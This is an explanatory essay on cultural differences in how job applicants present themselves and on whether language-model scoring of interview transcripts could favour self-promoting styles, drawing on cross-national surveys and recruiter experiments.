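# Cultural differences in how job applicants present themselves, and how language models score them

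## Job interviews, self-presentation and scoring by language model

Job interviewers judge what applicants say and, knowingly or not, how they say it, such as how openly they claim credit for a success and how much they qualify the claim. This manner varies with country and upbringing as well as personality. Some employers now use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to read and grade interview answers. Researchers have begun to ask whether the grades favour applicants from cultures where it is normal to talk openly about one's own achievements.

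Psychologists use the term self-presentation for everything applicants do to shape the impression they make, including what they stress, soften or leave out. *Personal Values and Intended Self-Presentation during Job Interviews* (Bye, Sandal and colleagues, 2011) separates assertive tactics, which build up an image, from defensive ones, such as excuses and apologies, which repair it. Assertive tactics include self-promotion, in which applicants state their skills and achievements to seem competent, and ingratiation, in which they try to be liked. These tactics need not be dishonest. Faking means consciously distorting an answer, and an applicant who tells the better of two true examples is not doing that. Modesty is also a form of self-presentation, because applicants who play down a success come across as humble, hardworking colleagues, which some workplaces prefer.

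Much of an applicant's chance to present themselves comes from the past-behaviour question, which asks for an example from their own experience ("Tell me about a time when..."). American employers put great weight on such examples. According to NACE's *Job Outlook 2026 Spring Update* (2026), a survey by an association of US colleges and employers, students who want to show their skills can best prepare by having examples ready of problems they used those skills to solve. Most interview advice recommends answering with a STAR story, which describes the situation, task, action and result in that order.

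Here is an invented STAR story from someone who worked at the front desk of a clinic.

> Last spring our clinic kept booking two patients into the same slot. My manager asked me to find out why. I went through three months of records, found that the two reception desks were saving to different calendars, and merged the calendars. Double bookings fell from twenty a week to two.

And here is the same person describing the same weeks in another manner.

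> We had some trouble at the clinic last spring with patients booked into the same slot, which was hard on everybody at the desks. We looked back through three months of records, and it turned out that the desks were saving to different calendars, so we combined the calendars. I think it helped. After that there were perhaps two double bookings a week instead of twenty.

The records, calendars and numbers are the same in both versions. The first version promotes the speaker, while the second credits the team and hedges with "I think" and "perhaps". Most career advisers would tell the second speaker to practise the first version.

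They would have a point. A listener who hears only the second version does not learn whether the speaker or a colleague found the fault, and an employer hiring one of them has good reason to want to know. The "I" and "we" accounts therefore differ in both style and information. A live interviewer can get the missing information by asking "And what was your part in that?", but a recorded interview with a fixed list of questions does not allow follow-up questions.

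### Averages and stereotypes

Suppose applicants more often give the "I" account in one country and the "we" account in another. This is a difference in averages, and many people in each country may still talk like the typical applicant from the other. A stereotype applies the average to every individual, for example by assuming that an applicant will be modest because she comes from a country where applicants tend to be modest.

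Popular ideas about which countries are modest are also unreliable. Bye and colleagues asked 1,474 students in Germany, Ghana, Norway and Turkey how they intended to present themselves in an interview for a job they wanted. The Ghanaian and Turkish students scored significantly higher than the German and Norwegian ones. The questionnaire counted humble tactics as well as boastful ones, so the result does not mean that Ghanaians boast more than Germans, but it fits badly with the idea that Westerners are pushy and everyone else is reticent. The study also shows how much a measured difference can depend on study design. When the researchers accounted for acquiescence (a general tendency to agree with questionnaire statements) in their statistical model, the differences between the countries shrank by 52.8%. They interpreted that tendency as a communication style in its own right, but a more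 sceptical reader could take it as a sign that the questionnaire partly measured how people fill in questionnaires.

Averages and stereotypes can each produce a group gap (a difference between the average scores of two groups of applicants), but in different ways. If a scorer rewards the "I" account, the group that uses it more will score higher on average, even if the scorer doesn't know who belongs to which group. If a scorer instead reacts to a foreign name or an accent, it can mark down a member of the group who tells a perfect STAR story. The raw gap looks the same in both cases, so researchers tell them apart with a matched test, an experiment that keeps the content of an answer fixed and changes one feature, such as the name or the hedging. The two causes also need different remedies. An employer who added half a point for every applicant from a supposedly modest country would also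 raise the scores of applicants from that country who boast.

### From recording to shortlist

In *Invisible Filters*, Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) built a language model scorer for research and described it in enough detail to show how such a system works.

Applicants record their answers alone by webcam, at a time they choose, in response to questions on a web page. Rao and colleagues asked each person five questions. One was an opener such as "Tell me about yourself", and the other four came at random from a pool that covered work experience, leadership, personality, career goals, skills and behaviour in particular situations. Each answer could last up to five minutes.

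Speech-recognition software then turns the sound into a transcript. Rao and colleagues used Whisper, a program from OpenAI. The transcript contains the applicant's words but not their face or voice, so an accent can do harm only if it causes transcription errors. The researchers also replaced names and cities with placeholders such as "Person X" and "City Y".

The language model receives the transcript and a scoring prompt containing the criteria. In this study, the prompt contained instructions to act as a recruiter in a first-round interview for an unspecified professional job, and not to speculate about who the candidate was. It also listed eleven statements, each to be scored from 1 to 5. Three were on hireability, three on positive impression, four on self-promotion and one on storytelling. The score for each of these four headings was the average of its statements. Two models, OpenAI's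 GPT-4o and Google's Gemini Flash 1.5, scored every transcript separately. Both are well behind the models of late 2026, but the other steps would be much the same today.

Finally, the employer draws up a shortlist by ranking applicants by score and inviting those above a cutoff to the next round, with or without a person checking the scores first.

The prompt defined storytelling as answering a past-behaviour question with a narrative that gives the situation, task, action and results, which is the STAR format. Self-promotion was also a criterion. A model that followed these instructions would give the clinic worker's first answer more points than the second, even if it had no hidden preference. The definition of positive impression is also a poor fit for transcripts, because it mentions the influence of non-verbal behaviour, which they don't contain.

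### How common it is

Firms that sell hiring software publish most of the large numbers on this subject, so the figures here come instead from the Institute of Student Employers (ISE), a British membership body for organisations that recruit students and school leavers. ISE's *How are employers using AI in early careers recruitment?* (2025) reports that people alone still ran 94 to 100% of in-person interviews, group tasks, role plays and case studies. Selection by AI alone was uncommon, reaching 15% for game-based assessments and 8% for psychometric tests other than the usual numerical and verbal ones. People and AI shared the work more often, at 30% for assessments of behaviour or values and 42% for strengths-based tests. In future, 62% of employers expected to use AI in recruitment.

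A year later, the situation in Britain had changed little. *Resourcing and talent planning report 2026* (2026), from the CIPD, the professional body for personnel managers, calls the adoption of many recruitment technologies "fairly limited", with gradual growth in applicant tracking systems, online tests and software for new starters. The recruitment firm Omni RMS supported the report, but such a firm has little reason to understate adoption.

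Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026) reports a poll by Greenhouse, which sells recruiting software. Of 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in the United States, Britain, Ireland, Germany and Australia, 52% said their organisations already used structured AI interviews, and 73% said they either used them or planned to start within a year. These figures may differ from those in the British surveys partly because the countries and dates differ, and probably also because of the wording. An "AI interview" can mean that software asks the questions, grades the answers, or both. HR Dive reported on a 2025 poll by a résumé-building firm in which 34% of companies that used AI in hiring used it for interviews, and only half of those let it conduct the interview.

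Neither the ISE article nor CIPD's key findings give a separate figure for interview answers scored by a language model. The share among employers at large is likely well under Greenhouse's half and rising, because employers continue to receive more applications than they can readily follow up with interviews. ISE (2026) counted a record 141 applications for every graduate role in Britain. Greenhouse advises employers to have a recruiter review the AI's scores before anyone advances or is rejected. How much protection that offers depends on whether the recruiter ever overrules a score, and on whether the recruiter prefers the same kinds of answers that the model scores highly.

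### Four links in the argument

The worry about cultural bias in these systems holds only if groups differ in style on average, the scorer rewards one of the styles, the style has no bearing on the job, and many employers use the same scorer or scorers similar enough to have the same effect.

The four-country survey gives some support to the claim that groups differ, but it recorded what people said they would do in an interview, which may not match what they do. Only recordings of interviews can show how often applicants tell stories or say "we".

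Bye and colleagues cite ten earlier studies to support the statement that self-presentation influences how human interviewers see and rate candidates. A language model influenced in the same way has not created a new problem, so a study of models needs people's ratings of the same answers as a baseline before it can conclude that automation made the problem worse. A model can pick up its preference for a style from the text and ratings in its training, or from the scoring criteria, as the storytelling heading shows. The self-promotion heading in the prompt by Rao and colleagues draws on a scale that Bolino and Turnley published in 1999. Bye and colleagues list that scale among the instruments that researchers developed in North America and that may not carry over to other cultures, but the prompt applies criteria based on it to applicants from elsewhere.

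Job-relevance is the hardest link to test. A trait is job-relevant if it predicts how well a person will do the job. Someone who sells software needs to state its merits with conviction, so an employer might fairly want to hear them describe their own merits that way. It is much less clear why someone who maintains the software should have to. Interview scores cannot settle the question for either job, because the style and the score come from the same short conversation. Testing job-relevance requires records of how people worked after they were hired. Even those records can mislead when they consist of a manager's ratings, because the manager may share the dominant norm, the manner of speaking that evaluators in a given labour market treat as normal and reward. A manager who likes confident talkers will rate them highly for the same reason the interviewer did.

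The last link is scale. When one recruiter dislikes hedging, a hesitant applicant loses one job, and the next recruiter may find the same hesitancy thoughtful. If forty employers use the same model with similar criteria, and that model scores hedging low, the applicant is at the same disadvantage with all forty. A gap in style can exist without this link, but it would then be a local nuisance of the kind job seekers have always faced.

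### The gap that style alone produces

The first two links combine in a simple formula. Call the groups A and B, and let *k* run over the features of style that affect the score, such as hedges or stated results. The part of the group gap that comes from style is

$$G = \sum_k w_k\,(\bar{x}_{A,k} - \bar{x}_{B,k})$$

where $w_k$ is the scorer's weight on feature *k*, that is, the number of points that one more unit of the feature adds or takes away, and $\bar{x}_{A,k}$ and $\bar{x}_{B,k}$ are the average amounts of that feature in each group's answers. The product explains why both links have to hold. If the groups speak alike, the bracket is zero, and if the scorer ignores the feature, the weight is.

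Take three features and some invented numbers, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Feature | Weight (points) | Average, group A | Average, group B | Contribution to gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements of own achievement, per answer | +0.10 | 5 | 3 | +0.20 |
| Share of answers that state a result | +0.40 | 0.7 | 0.5 | +0.08 |
| Hedges, per answer | −0.05 | 3 | 5 | +0.10 |

The gap is 0.38 points in favour of group A. Hedging adds to the gap because it has a negative weight in the score and group A hedges less.

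A small difference in average scores can produce a large difference in pass rates, even when the two groups' scores overlap heavily. Suppose scores on a five-point scale follow a bell curve in each group, with a standard deviation of 0.8 and averages of 3.5 for group A and 3.12 for group B. If the employer invites everyone who scores at least 3.5, half of group A and about 32% of group B pass. If a surplus of applicants leads the employer to raise the cutoff to 4.5, the shares fall to roughly 10.6% and 4.2%, which makes a member of group A two and a half times as likely to pass. Discrimination law covers such differences in pass rates under the term "adverse impact". Group membership is still a poor guide to an individual's score. If one applicant is chosen at random from each group, the one from group B will have the higher score about 37% of the time.

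The formula is a simplification, which affects how to read the evidence. A language model contains no list of weights for hedges and results, so researchers have to estimate them from outside, by changing one feature at a time or by fitting a statistical model to many scored answers. The weights may also depend on each other. If a hedge lowers the score more in an answer that never reaches a result than in one that ends with a firm number, a plain sum will be inaccurate. Contributions can also cancel out, so a group that hedges a great deal but tells complete stories might show no gap in scores.

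A gap in real interviews will also reflect factors that the formula leaves out, such as differences in work experience, English fluency or transcript accuracy. The arithmetic doesn't show whether the gap is fair. If people who state their results plainly also did the job better, some of the 0.38 points would be justified.

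## What applicants in different countries say they would do: the ten-country survey

The main survey of how applicants intend to present themselves, *Intended Self-Presentation Tactics in Job Interviews* (Sandal, van de Vijver and colleagues, 2014), covers 3,509 university students in ten countries. The students came from Germany, Ghana, Hong Kong, Iran, Italy, Malaysia, Norway, Russia, Turkey and the United States, and answered in 2006 and 2007, according to *Did you participate in the survey on behavior during interviews?*, a University of Bergen web page of early results for participants. The four-country study by Bye and colleagues examines the German, Ghanaian, Norwegian and Turkish samples from this survey in more detail, so it can't count as independent confirmation.

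Researchers from several cultures wrote the questionnaire together because most earlier ones came from North America. Students imagined interviewing for an attractive job and rated how important it would be to behave in each of 27 ways, from 1 (little or no importance) to 5 (utmost importance). The behaviours belong to four tactics. Assertiveness means coming across as active, confident and good to work with. Individual excellence means focusing only on one's strengths. Accommodation means appearing humble, hardworking and ready to fit in. Pointing out obstacles means mentioning past setbacks, gaps in one's qualifications or family duties that might interfere with the job.

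Bye and colleagues give average scores for their four countries. The table uses the later names for the tactics instead of the older ones in their paper. For example, it lists "showing self-effacement" as "accommodation", which appears to be the same tactic.

| Tactic | Example | Germany | Norway | Turkey | Ghana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness | Stressing that colleagues mattered to one's past successes | 3.60 | 3.84 | 3.96 | 4.12 |
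| Individual excellence | Talking only about strengths | 2.81 | 3.17 | 3.11 | 3.44 |
| Accommodation | Behaving in a humble and sincere way | 3.42 | 3.51 | 3.79 | 3.84 |
| Pointing out obstacles | Describing setbacks in an earlier job and how one got over them | 2.36 | 2.57 | 3.14 | 2.92 |
| All 27 behaviours | | 3.09 | 3.32 | 3.56 | 3.62 |

The example for assertiveness is crediting the team, as the clinic worker did in the "we" version of the story, so a student who plans to do this scores higher for self-presentation. Only individual excellence, which covers four of the 27 behaviours, is close to what most people mean by boasting. In all four countries, students thought it more important to seem humble than to talk only about their strengths.

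### Hierarchy, inequality and the American exception

Sandal and colleagues found that students attached more importance to self-presentation if they came from countries with large income gaps, or from cultures that emphasise embeddedness, hierarchy and mastery. This is close to the opposite of the stereotype that Westerners are pushy and everyone else is reticent. Embeddedness is the idea that people are above all members of a group and should avoid disturbing its order. A hierarchical culture treats an unequal distribution of power as normal, and a culture of mastery encourages ambition and self-assertion.

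The result is somewhat less surprising if humility counts as a tactic. According to the University of Bergen page, applicants put more weight on a humble attitude in societies where power is unequally distributed, and less where equality matters. An applicant who expects to face a powerful interviewer has good reason to prepare a deferential manner carefully.

Humility can't be the whole explanation, though. The countries differed on all four tactics, but most on individual excellence, which is the boastful one, and on pointing out obstacles. The Ghanaian average for individual excellence is 0.63 points above the German one, a large gap on a five-point scale. Still, if the scores follow a bell curve, a German student picked at random would outscore a random Ghanaian student about a quarter of the time.

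The American students did not fit the general pattern. The psychologist Rob Yeung, in *Making an impression*, a short summary for accountants, reports that they scored "remarkably high" on all four tactics, even compared with students from other rich Western countries such as Germany and Norway. The Bergen researchers also found that Americans emphasized individual excellence more than other Westerners did, and remarked that this agreed with a common stereotype. The United States is unusually unequal for a rich country, however, so its students are less of an exception when inequality is taken into account.

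In a study by Molinsky, Russian immigrants who had been through job interviews in both Russia and the United States described selling oneself as more central to the American ones. *Med døren på gløtt* (Bye, Sandal and colleagues, 2011), a Norwegian report on job interviews with immigrants, cites the study.

Pointing out obstacles is harder to interpret. The Bergen researchers found it more common in poorer countries and speculated that applicants there face more real obstacles, such as power cuts and bad transport. Yeung lists Malaysia, Hong Kong and Iran as the places where students endorsed it most, and attributes this to saving face. The Bergen explanation fits Hong Kong poorly, since it is rich and has excellent trains, but saving face is an odd reason to volunteer that one lacks a qualification. This tactic has little to do with self-promotion, but it has a large effect on the overall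 scores. Turkey's total is about a quarter of a point above Norway's, and roughly two thirds of that difference comes from the eight questions about obstacles. The Norwegians scored slightly higher than the Turks on individual excellence, though the difference is too small to mean anything.

### How much personal values explain

To find out why the countries differed, Bye and colleagues gave the students 40 short descriptions of people, such as someone who thinks it important to be ambitious, and asked how much each person was like them. From the answers they worked out how much each student cared about achievement, security, benevolence and so on, compared with their other values.

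Students who valued achievement or security more also planned more self-presentation. The link was similar in all four countries but weak, with standardised weights of 0.12 for achievement and 0.13 for security, where 1 would be a perfect relationship. Valuing conformity, which the researchers had expected to matter, made no difference.

Country accounted for about 22% of the variation in overall scores before any correction for values, and 17.6% after correcting for achievement, security and benevolence. These three values therefore explained 19.6% of the difference between countries. Security probably explains most of that, because Ghanaians and Turks valued it much more than Germans and Norwegians did, which matches the order of their self-presentation scores. Achievement does not match the scores at all, because the Germans valued it most and planned the least self-presentation.

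Bye and colleagues suggest that applicants in poorer countries, with high unemployment and weaker welfare systems, may be more eager to make a good impression. A job may matter more to people who have less to fall back on. If so, some of what looks like a cultural way of speaking is a response to economic risk, and it might change within a few years of the economy improving.

### Do people use the rating scale in the same way?

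A rating of 4 may not mean the same thing in Turkey as in Norway. To measure acquiescence, the general habit of agreeing, Bye and colleagues checked whether students said they resembled people with opposite values, such as someone who wants power over others and someone who wants everybody treated equally. On a scale from −1 to +1, average acquiescence was 0.14 in Norway, 0.21 in Germany, 0.53 in Ghana and 0.63 in Turkey. Adding this measure to the model shrank the differences between the countries by 52.8%, and country then accounted for 8.3% of the variation.

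Acquiescence can't explain all the differences between countries, since the Germans agreed more readily than the Norwegians but scored lower on self-presentation. It is also unlikely to explain the American scores, because it is usually stronger in poorer and more group-centred countries.

A simple way to reduce the problem is to subtract each country's score for individual excellence from its score for accommodation. If Turkish students tick higher boxes for everything, the habit raises both scores, and the subtraction removes it. Accommodation scores higher by 0.34 points in Norway, 0.40 in Ghana, 0.61 in Germany and 0.68 in Turkey. By this measure, Norway and Ghana lean furthest towards self-promotion, and Germany and Turkey lean furthest towards modesty, which doesn't easily fit a division between the West and everywhere else.

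These figures are rough because each of the two tactics was measured with only four questions, and students who rated one question highly did not reliably rate the other three highly. Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of this consistency, was between 0.44 and 0.57 for the two tactics, while researchers generally want at least 0.7. The overall score was more consistent, at 0.73 to 0.81, but it combines boasting with humility and warnings about family duties.

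### Switzerland, Iceland and the United States

In *Applicants' Self-presentational Behavior across Cultures*, König, Hafsteinsson and colleagues (2011) surveyed applicants in Switzerland and Iceland about their actual behaviour and compared the answers with American results that other researchers had published. The Swiss and Icelandic applicants behaved much alike, and used favourable self-presentation significantly less often than the Americans.

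People don't like to admit that they exaggerated in an interview, so the researchers used the randomised response technique, which hides each person's answer behind a chance event. König, Langer and colleagues (2020), in *Economic Predictors of Differences in Interview Faking Between Countries*, explain the version with dice. Before answering a question, participants roll a die that nobody else sees. If it shows 1 or 2, they mark "true" whatever they did. If it shows anything else, they answer honestly. A "true" therefore gives nobody away, but the researchers can still work out the share for the whole group. If π is the share of people who really did something and λ is the share who mark "true", then

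$$\lambda = \frac{1}{3} + \frac{2}{3}\,\pi, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi = \frac{3\lambda - 1}{2}$$

If 40% of a group mark "true", about 10% of the group actually did what the statement describes. Participants in Iceland and the United States used a random list of ones and zeros instead of dice, which works on the same principle.

This protection makes the estimates less precise. With the Swiss sample of 298 people, an estimate of 10% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, compared with about three for a direct question. The method also depends on people following the die's instructions. Someone who is unwilling to mark "true" beside a statement about lying, even when the die requires it, pushes the estimate down. The researchers excluded 48 Swiss participants who admitted that they had not fully followed the instructions, but others may have done the same without admitting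 it. If this reluctance is more common in some countries than in others, it will look like a difference in honesty.

The 2020 study extended the comparison to 3,839 students and recent graduates in 20 countries. Here are the estimated percentages for six of them.

| In the last application | Switzerland | Iceland | Germany | Japan | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated good qualities such as being hardworking | 6 | 17 | 12 | 48 | 36 | 56 |
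| Exaggerated skills | 13 | 23 | 31 | 29 | 48 | 51 |
| Exaggerated work experience | 1 | 8 | 16 | 23 | 40 | 45 |
| Claimed experience they did not have | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 13 | 23 |
| Tried to seem more agreeable than they were | 13 | 18 | 27 | 61 | 92 | 41 |
| Played down weaknesses | 49 | 40 | 54 | 52 | 72 | 62 |
| Average of all 11 questions | 8 | 13 | 17 | 30 | 40 | 39 |

China and the United States have the highest averages of the 20 countries, and Georgia, Romania and Switzerland the lowest. Japan, despite its reputation for modesty, is well above Germany. Nearly all the Chinese applicants tried to seem more agreeable than they were, while the Americans were more inclined to inflate their qualities and experience. *How much self-presentation behavior do applicants from the United Arab Emirates exhibit?* (Husain, Dayan and colleagues, 2018), whose data are part of the larger study, placed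 the Emirates below the United States and China but above Iceland and Switzerland, even though Emirati culture values modesty.

The 2011 paper had suggested that unemployment and modesty might explain why countries differ. The larger study found no significant correlation between exaggeration and either unemployment or income per head. It did find a correlation of 0.53 with income inequality, but this was based on only 19 countries, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Still, inequality was also associated with more self-presentation in the ten-country survey, which used a different questionnaire and shared only four countries with the larger study.

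The American figures need caution because they come from a study published in 2003 of 221 people with an average age of 19, whereas the Swiss averaged 27. A teenager applying for a first job has less experience to describe, and so is more tempted to invent some. The questions also don't measure honest self-promotion. The clinic worker who said "I merged the calendars" could truthfully answer "no" to every question about exaggeration. The Swiss may be just as willing as Americans to describe a real success, but less willing to exaggerate it.

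### From students' plans to interviews

Bye and colleagues defend their use of intentions by citing a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, in which intentions predicted behaviour well. They also acknowledge that rating a tactic as important is different from using it often. A student can sincerely plan to stress her strengths and then fail to do so in a real interview. If that happens more in some countries than in others, a survey of intentions will misstate the differences between them. The dice studies come closer to measuring behaviour, but they still depend on what people remember and are willing to report.

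In *Cross-Cultural Differences in Applicant Faking on Personality Tests*, Fell and König (2016) had 3,678 employees in 43 countries complete a personality test both honestly and as if they were applying for a job. The amount of distortion differed between countries and was related to their cultures, though not in the way the researchers had predicted. Because participants only imagined applying, the experiment shows how they think an applicant should look but not how many would distort their answers when a real job was at stake.

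Students are an imperfect stand-in for the workforce, and what they studied differed between countries. Over nine in ten of the Ghanaians were studying psychology, alone or with another subject, and about half of the Turks were studying business. Bye and colleagues corrected for age and sex, which changed almost nothing, but they did not correct for subject. Business students may well give more thought than others to making an impression.

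Students and job seekers can answer differently even when they share a country and a language. Sandal, Bye and colleagues (2009), in *Rekrutting i flerkulturelle samfunn*, gave a shortened version of the questionnaire to immigrants and native Norwegians, including job seekers at employment offices. Among Norwegian job seekers, 18.6% thought it very important to talk only about their strengths, nearly twice the 9.9% among Norwegian students.

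The differences between immigrants and Norwegians were larger still. Only 8.1% of Norwegian job seekers thought it very important to say that they were the best at everything they did, compared with 19.1% of immigrants from Western Europe, North America and Oceania, 47.8% of those from East Asia and 61.7% of those from sub-Saharan Africa. But immigrants from outside the West were no less inclined to share credit. In each of these groups, between 64% and 86% thought it very important to say that colleagues had contributed to their past results, compared with 62.2% of Norwegian job seekers.

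Norwegians often say they are modest, and their answers may reflect that. Sandal and colleagues suggest that the answers may equally reflect a preference for authenticity, since an applicant who admits a weakness seems honest and mature. They also point out that immigrants may present an idealised picture because they expect employers to judge them more harshly. In that case their answers reflect the experience of applying for work as a foreigner, and they might have answered differently at home. Immigrants who already had jobs gave answers closer to the Norwegian ones, but they had also lived in Norway longer and had more education, so it isn't clear that work changed their views.

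### What "Western self-promotion" can mean

These surveys don't support the idea that Western applicants in general promote themselves more than others. German and Norwegian students planned less self-presentation than Ghanaian and Turkish students, and Swiss and Icelandic applicants reported exaggerating much less than Chinese applicants. Differences in how people use rating scales weaken the first comparison, but removing those differences doesn't show Western students promoting themselves more.

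The phrase makes more sense as a loose name for an American norm. Americans scored high in the ten-country survey and in the dice studies, and American researchers developed many of the questionnaires psychologists use to define self-promotion. Employers elsewhere can adopt the same norm through interview training, textbooks and scoring criteria, even if local applicants are not used to it. How far they have done so is a separate question, and recruiters' reactions to modest applicants vary between countries.

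This changes who might be at a disadvantage if an automated scorer gives higher scores to the American style of self-presentation. A Swiss applicant who won't exaggerate a skill or a Norwegian who volunteers a weakness could lose out, but a test that sorts applicants into "Western" and "non-Western" would put both in the group that is supposed to benefit. Applicants from Ghana or China might do better than the stereotype suggests on criteria that reward confidence, but still lose points for how they build a story or share credit.

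## How recruiters judge modest and self-promoting applicants: experiments in Switzerland and Canada

Modesty harms applicants only where recruiters mark it down, and recruiters may not do so everywhere. *Self-promoting and modest job applicants in different cultures* (Schmid Mast, Frauendorfer and Popovic, 2011) compared 44 recruiters from Switzerland with 40 from Canada. All were native French speakers, so a difference in language could not explain a difference in their ratings. The researchers expected the Canadians to prefer a self-promoting applicant to a modest one. They expected the Swiss to like the self-promoting applicant less than the Canadians did, but not necessarily less than the modest one.

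Fradera (2011), in *When self-promoting won't help you get a job offer*, describes an experiment in which each recruiter watched one of two videos of an actor in a job interview. The bare facts were the same in both scripts. The self-promoting applicant credited his successes to his own qualities and blamed his failures on circumstances. He spoke quickly and fluently, made plenty of eye contact, sat in a relaxed way and said things like "I think that I am excellent in everything I do". The modest applicant credited his successes to circumstances and blamed himself for his failures. He paused often, said "I'm not sure" and fidgeted.

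The recruiters then rated how likely they would be to hire him.

| Recruiters | Self-promoting applicant | Modest applicant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian | 54% | 21% | 33 points |
| Swiss | 29% | 24% | 5 points |

The Swiss recruiters were nearly indifferent, rating the self-promoting applicant 5 points higher than the modest one. Only about 22 of them saw each video, so this estimate is imprecise. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error would be about 15 points, and Swiss recruiters could moderately prefer either applicant. The difference between the countries is more certain, because the Canadian preference for the self-promoting applicant was 28 points larger and the margin of error on that 28-point difference would be about 21.

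The two countries differed almost entirely in how recruiters rated the self-promoting applicant. The modest applicant got about the same rating in both. By these figures, if he moved from Geneva to Montreal, his own rating would hardly change, but he would lose ground to self-promoting competitors because recruiters would rate them much higher there than in Geneva.

### Why self-promotion worked

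Schmid Mast and colleagues found that recruiters were more willing to hire the self-promoter because they thought he was more competent. Since the facts were the same, his manner must have created that impression. It is less certain that the impression made recruiters more willing to hire him, because the researchers could randomly assign the videos but not the recruiters' opinions of his competence. A recruiter who simply liked him might have rated him highly on both competence and hireability.

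Still, it can be sensible to read competence into a confident manner. As an invented example, suppose that in one country 80% of able applicants and 40% of weak ones talk confidently about themselves. A confident answer then doubles the odds that the applicant is able, and a modest answer cuts the odds to a third of what they were. If the shares in another country are 30% and 25%, a confident answer there raises the odds by only a fifth, and a modest one barely changes them. Even a recruiter who doesn't dislike modesty or foreigners could therefore learn a useful rule from local applicants and then misjudge a newcomer from a place where able people seldom boast.

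This reasoning doesn't fully explain the Swiss ratings. In the dice surveys by König and colleagues, Swiss applicants reported very little exaggeration, so a Swiss recruiter has more reason than most to believe a confident claim. Perhaps the applicant's manner put the recruiters off. They also rated how self-promoting he seemed, on a measure that included pretentiousness, and "excellent in everything I do" is pretentious. It is also poor evidence, since it mentions no achievement that anyone could check. A Swiss recruiter unmoved by that sentence might be impressed by a specific claim such as "I merged the calendars".

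The videos also differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of modesty, because they didn't separate how applicants described their work from how nervous they seemed. Some of the 33 points may reflect a preference for relaxed applicants over nervous ones, which recruiters in most places probably share to some degree. This matters for language models that score transcripts, which keep the claims of credit and the words "I'm not sure" but omit eye contact, posture and fidgeting. The experiment doesn't show how much of the Canadian preference would remain without those cues.

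It is also unclear whether national culture explains the contrast. Fradera describes Canada as an "Anglo" culture of people who see themselves as unique, proactive and forceful. But these Canadians were native French speakers, most of whom live in Quebec, so the label doesn't fit them well. With only two countries, any other difference between them, such as how recruiters train or how hard it is to dismiss a bad hire, could also be the cause.

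Recruiters within a country differ too. Derous (2017), in *Ethnic Minorities' Impression Management in the Interview*, showed 163 Flemish recruiters in Belgium a ten-minute interview with a man of Arab or Moroccan descent who was applying for a front-office job. Depending on the version, he claimed credit for good results, voiced opinions the interviewer was likely to share, or did neither. Overall, his tactic did not significantly affect his ratings. But recruiters who favoured the dominance of their own group over others, and those who considered themselves experienced interviewers, rated him lower when he claimed credit than when he agreed with the interviewer.

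Derous chose these tactics after a focus group and a small survey. On a five-point scale, respondents of Arab or Moroccan descent rated claiming credit, even undeserved credit, at 3.63, compared with 3.06 among Flemish respondents. With only 32 respondents, the survey is weak evidence, but it suggests a group difference opposite to the one people usually worry about, with some recruiters penalising minority applicants for promoting themselves too much.

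### Narcissism and East Asian heritage

In the Swiss and Canadian experiment, an actor followed a script. In *Self-presentation style in job interviews*, Paulhus, Westlake and colleagues (2013) studied people who habitually promote themselves. They used questionnaires to measure narcissism, which here means an inflated view of oneself and a wish for admiration, traits that ordinary people have to varying degrees, rather than a diagnosis.

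In their first study, 72 people played job applicants on camera. Some expected an expert interviewer and others a non-expert. Those low in narcissism tended to promote themselves less when they expected an expert, perhaps because an expert is more likely to catch an overstatement. Narcissists tended to promote themselves more. "When feeling challenged, they tend to double down," co-author Peter Harms explained in Open's *Narcissism Pays*. Expecting an expert therefore widened the difference in self-promotion between narcissists and everyone else, but it did not change how much applicants tried to be liked.

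In the second study, 222 raters watched videos of applicants of European or East Asian heritage who had similar job skills but were high or low in narcissism. Narcissists of European heritage got the best ratings. When the researchers analysed the applicants' behaviour in detail, they found that narcissists got higher ratings mainly because they often praised themselves.

*Job interviews reward narcissists, punish applicants from modest cultures*, a statement from Paulhus's psychology department at the University of British Columbia, reports that participants of Japanese, Chinese and Korean heritage scored lower on narcissism and that raters were less likely to mark them "definitely hire". Paulhus concluded that the preference for narcissists "results in an indirect cultural bias – particularly against East Asians". The bias is indirect because it can arise from favouring a trait that East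 Asians show less of on average, without any hostility towards them.

The logic is sound, but the resulting gap may be small because it is the difference in narcissism between the groups multiplied by the effect of narcissism on the rating. Suppose the groups differ in narcissism by 0.3 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of narcissism raises the rating by 0.3 standard deviations. The gap in ratings is then 0.09 standard deviations. If half of the European-heritage applicants pass, about 46% of the East Asian applicants do. If the cutoff is higher and only 10% of the European-heritage applicants pass, 8.5% of the East Asian applicants do. A difference of that size would matter to a large employer, though an individual applicant would hardly notice it.

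Paulhus and colleagues traced the European-heritage advantage in the ratings mainly to active ingratiation, or efforts to be liked, so self-praise does not seem to account for the gap. Each heritage group included applicants high and low in narcissism, so a preference for narcissists can't fully explain why raters favored one group. The East Asian applicants seem to have lost points more for doing less to win the interviewer over than for being modest. That could still be an unfair cultural bias, but coaching these applicants to praise themselves more would leave much of the gap in place.

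The finding about ingratiation also fits poorly with what applicants in East Asia report. In the 20-country survey by König and colleagues, Chinese applicants were far more likely than Americans to say they had tried to seem agreeable. One possible explanation is that raters watching a video notice some ways of being agreeable more than others. An applicant who listens politely and doesn't contradict anyone may be trying just as hard as one who cracks jokes, but the jokes are easier to notice.

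Heritage is an imprecise measure of culture. It can put a student who arrived from Seoul last year in the same group as someone whose grandparents left Japan for Vancouver. It is also visible, so the raters may have reacted to applicants' faces as well as their behaviour. They might rate the same joke more favourably when it comes from an applicant of European descent. Ruling that out would require a test in which actors of different backgrounds perform the same script.

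Having 222 raters gives a more precise measure of how people react to each video, but a conclusion about East Asian applicants depends on how many of them appeared in the videos, and the whole first study had only 72 participants. The interviews were also simulated. Someone who wouldn't boast for a pretend job might do so for a real one when they need the money, and that change could be larger in one group than in the other.

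### Does self-promotion predict good work?

Paulhus said in the university's statement that boasting normally puts people off, "especially over repeated exposure". An interviewer sees an applicant for perhaps an hour, but colleagues may work with that person for years. If self-promoters were better workers, though, self-promotion would be useful evidence about applicants, and it would be harder to call recruiters unfair for favouring it.

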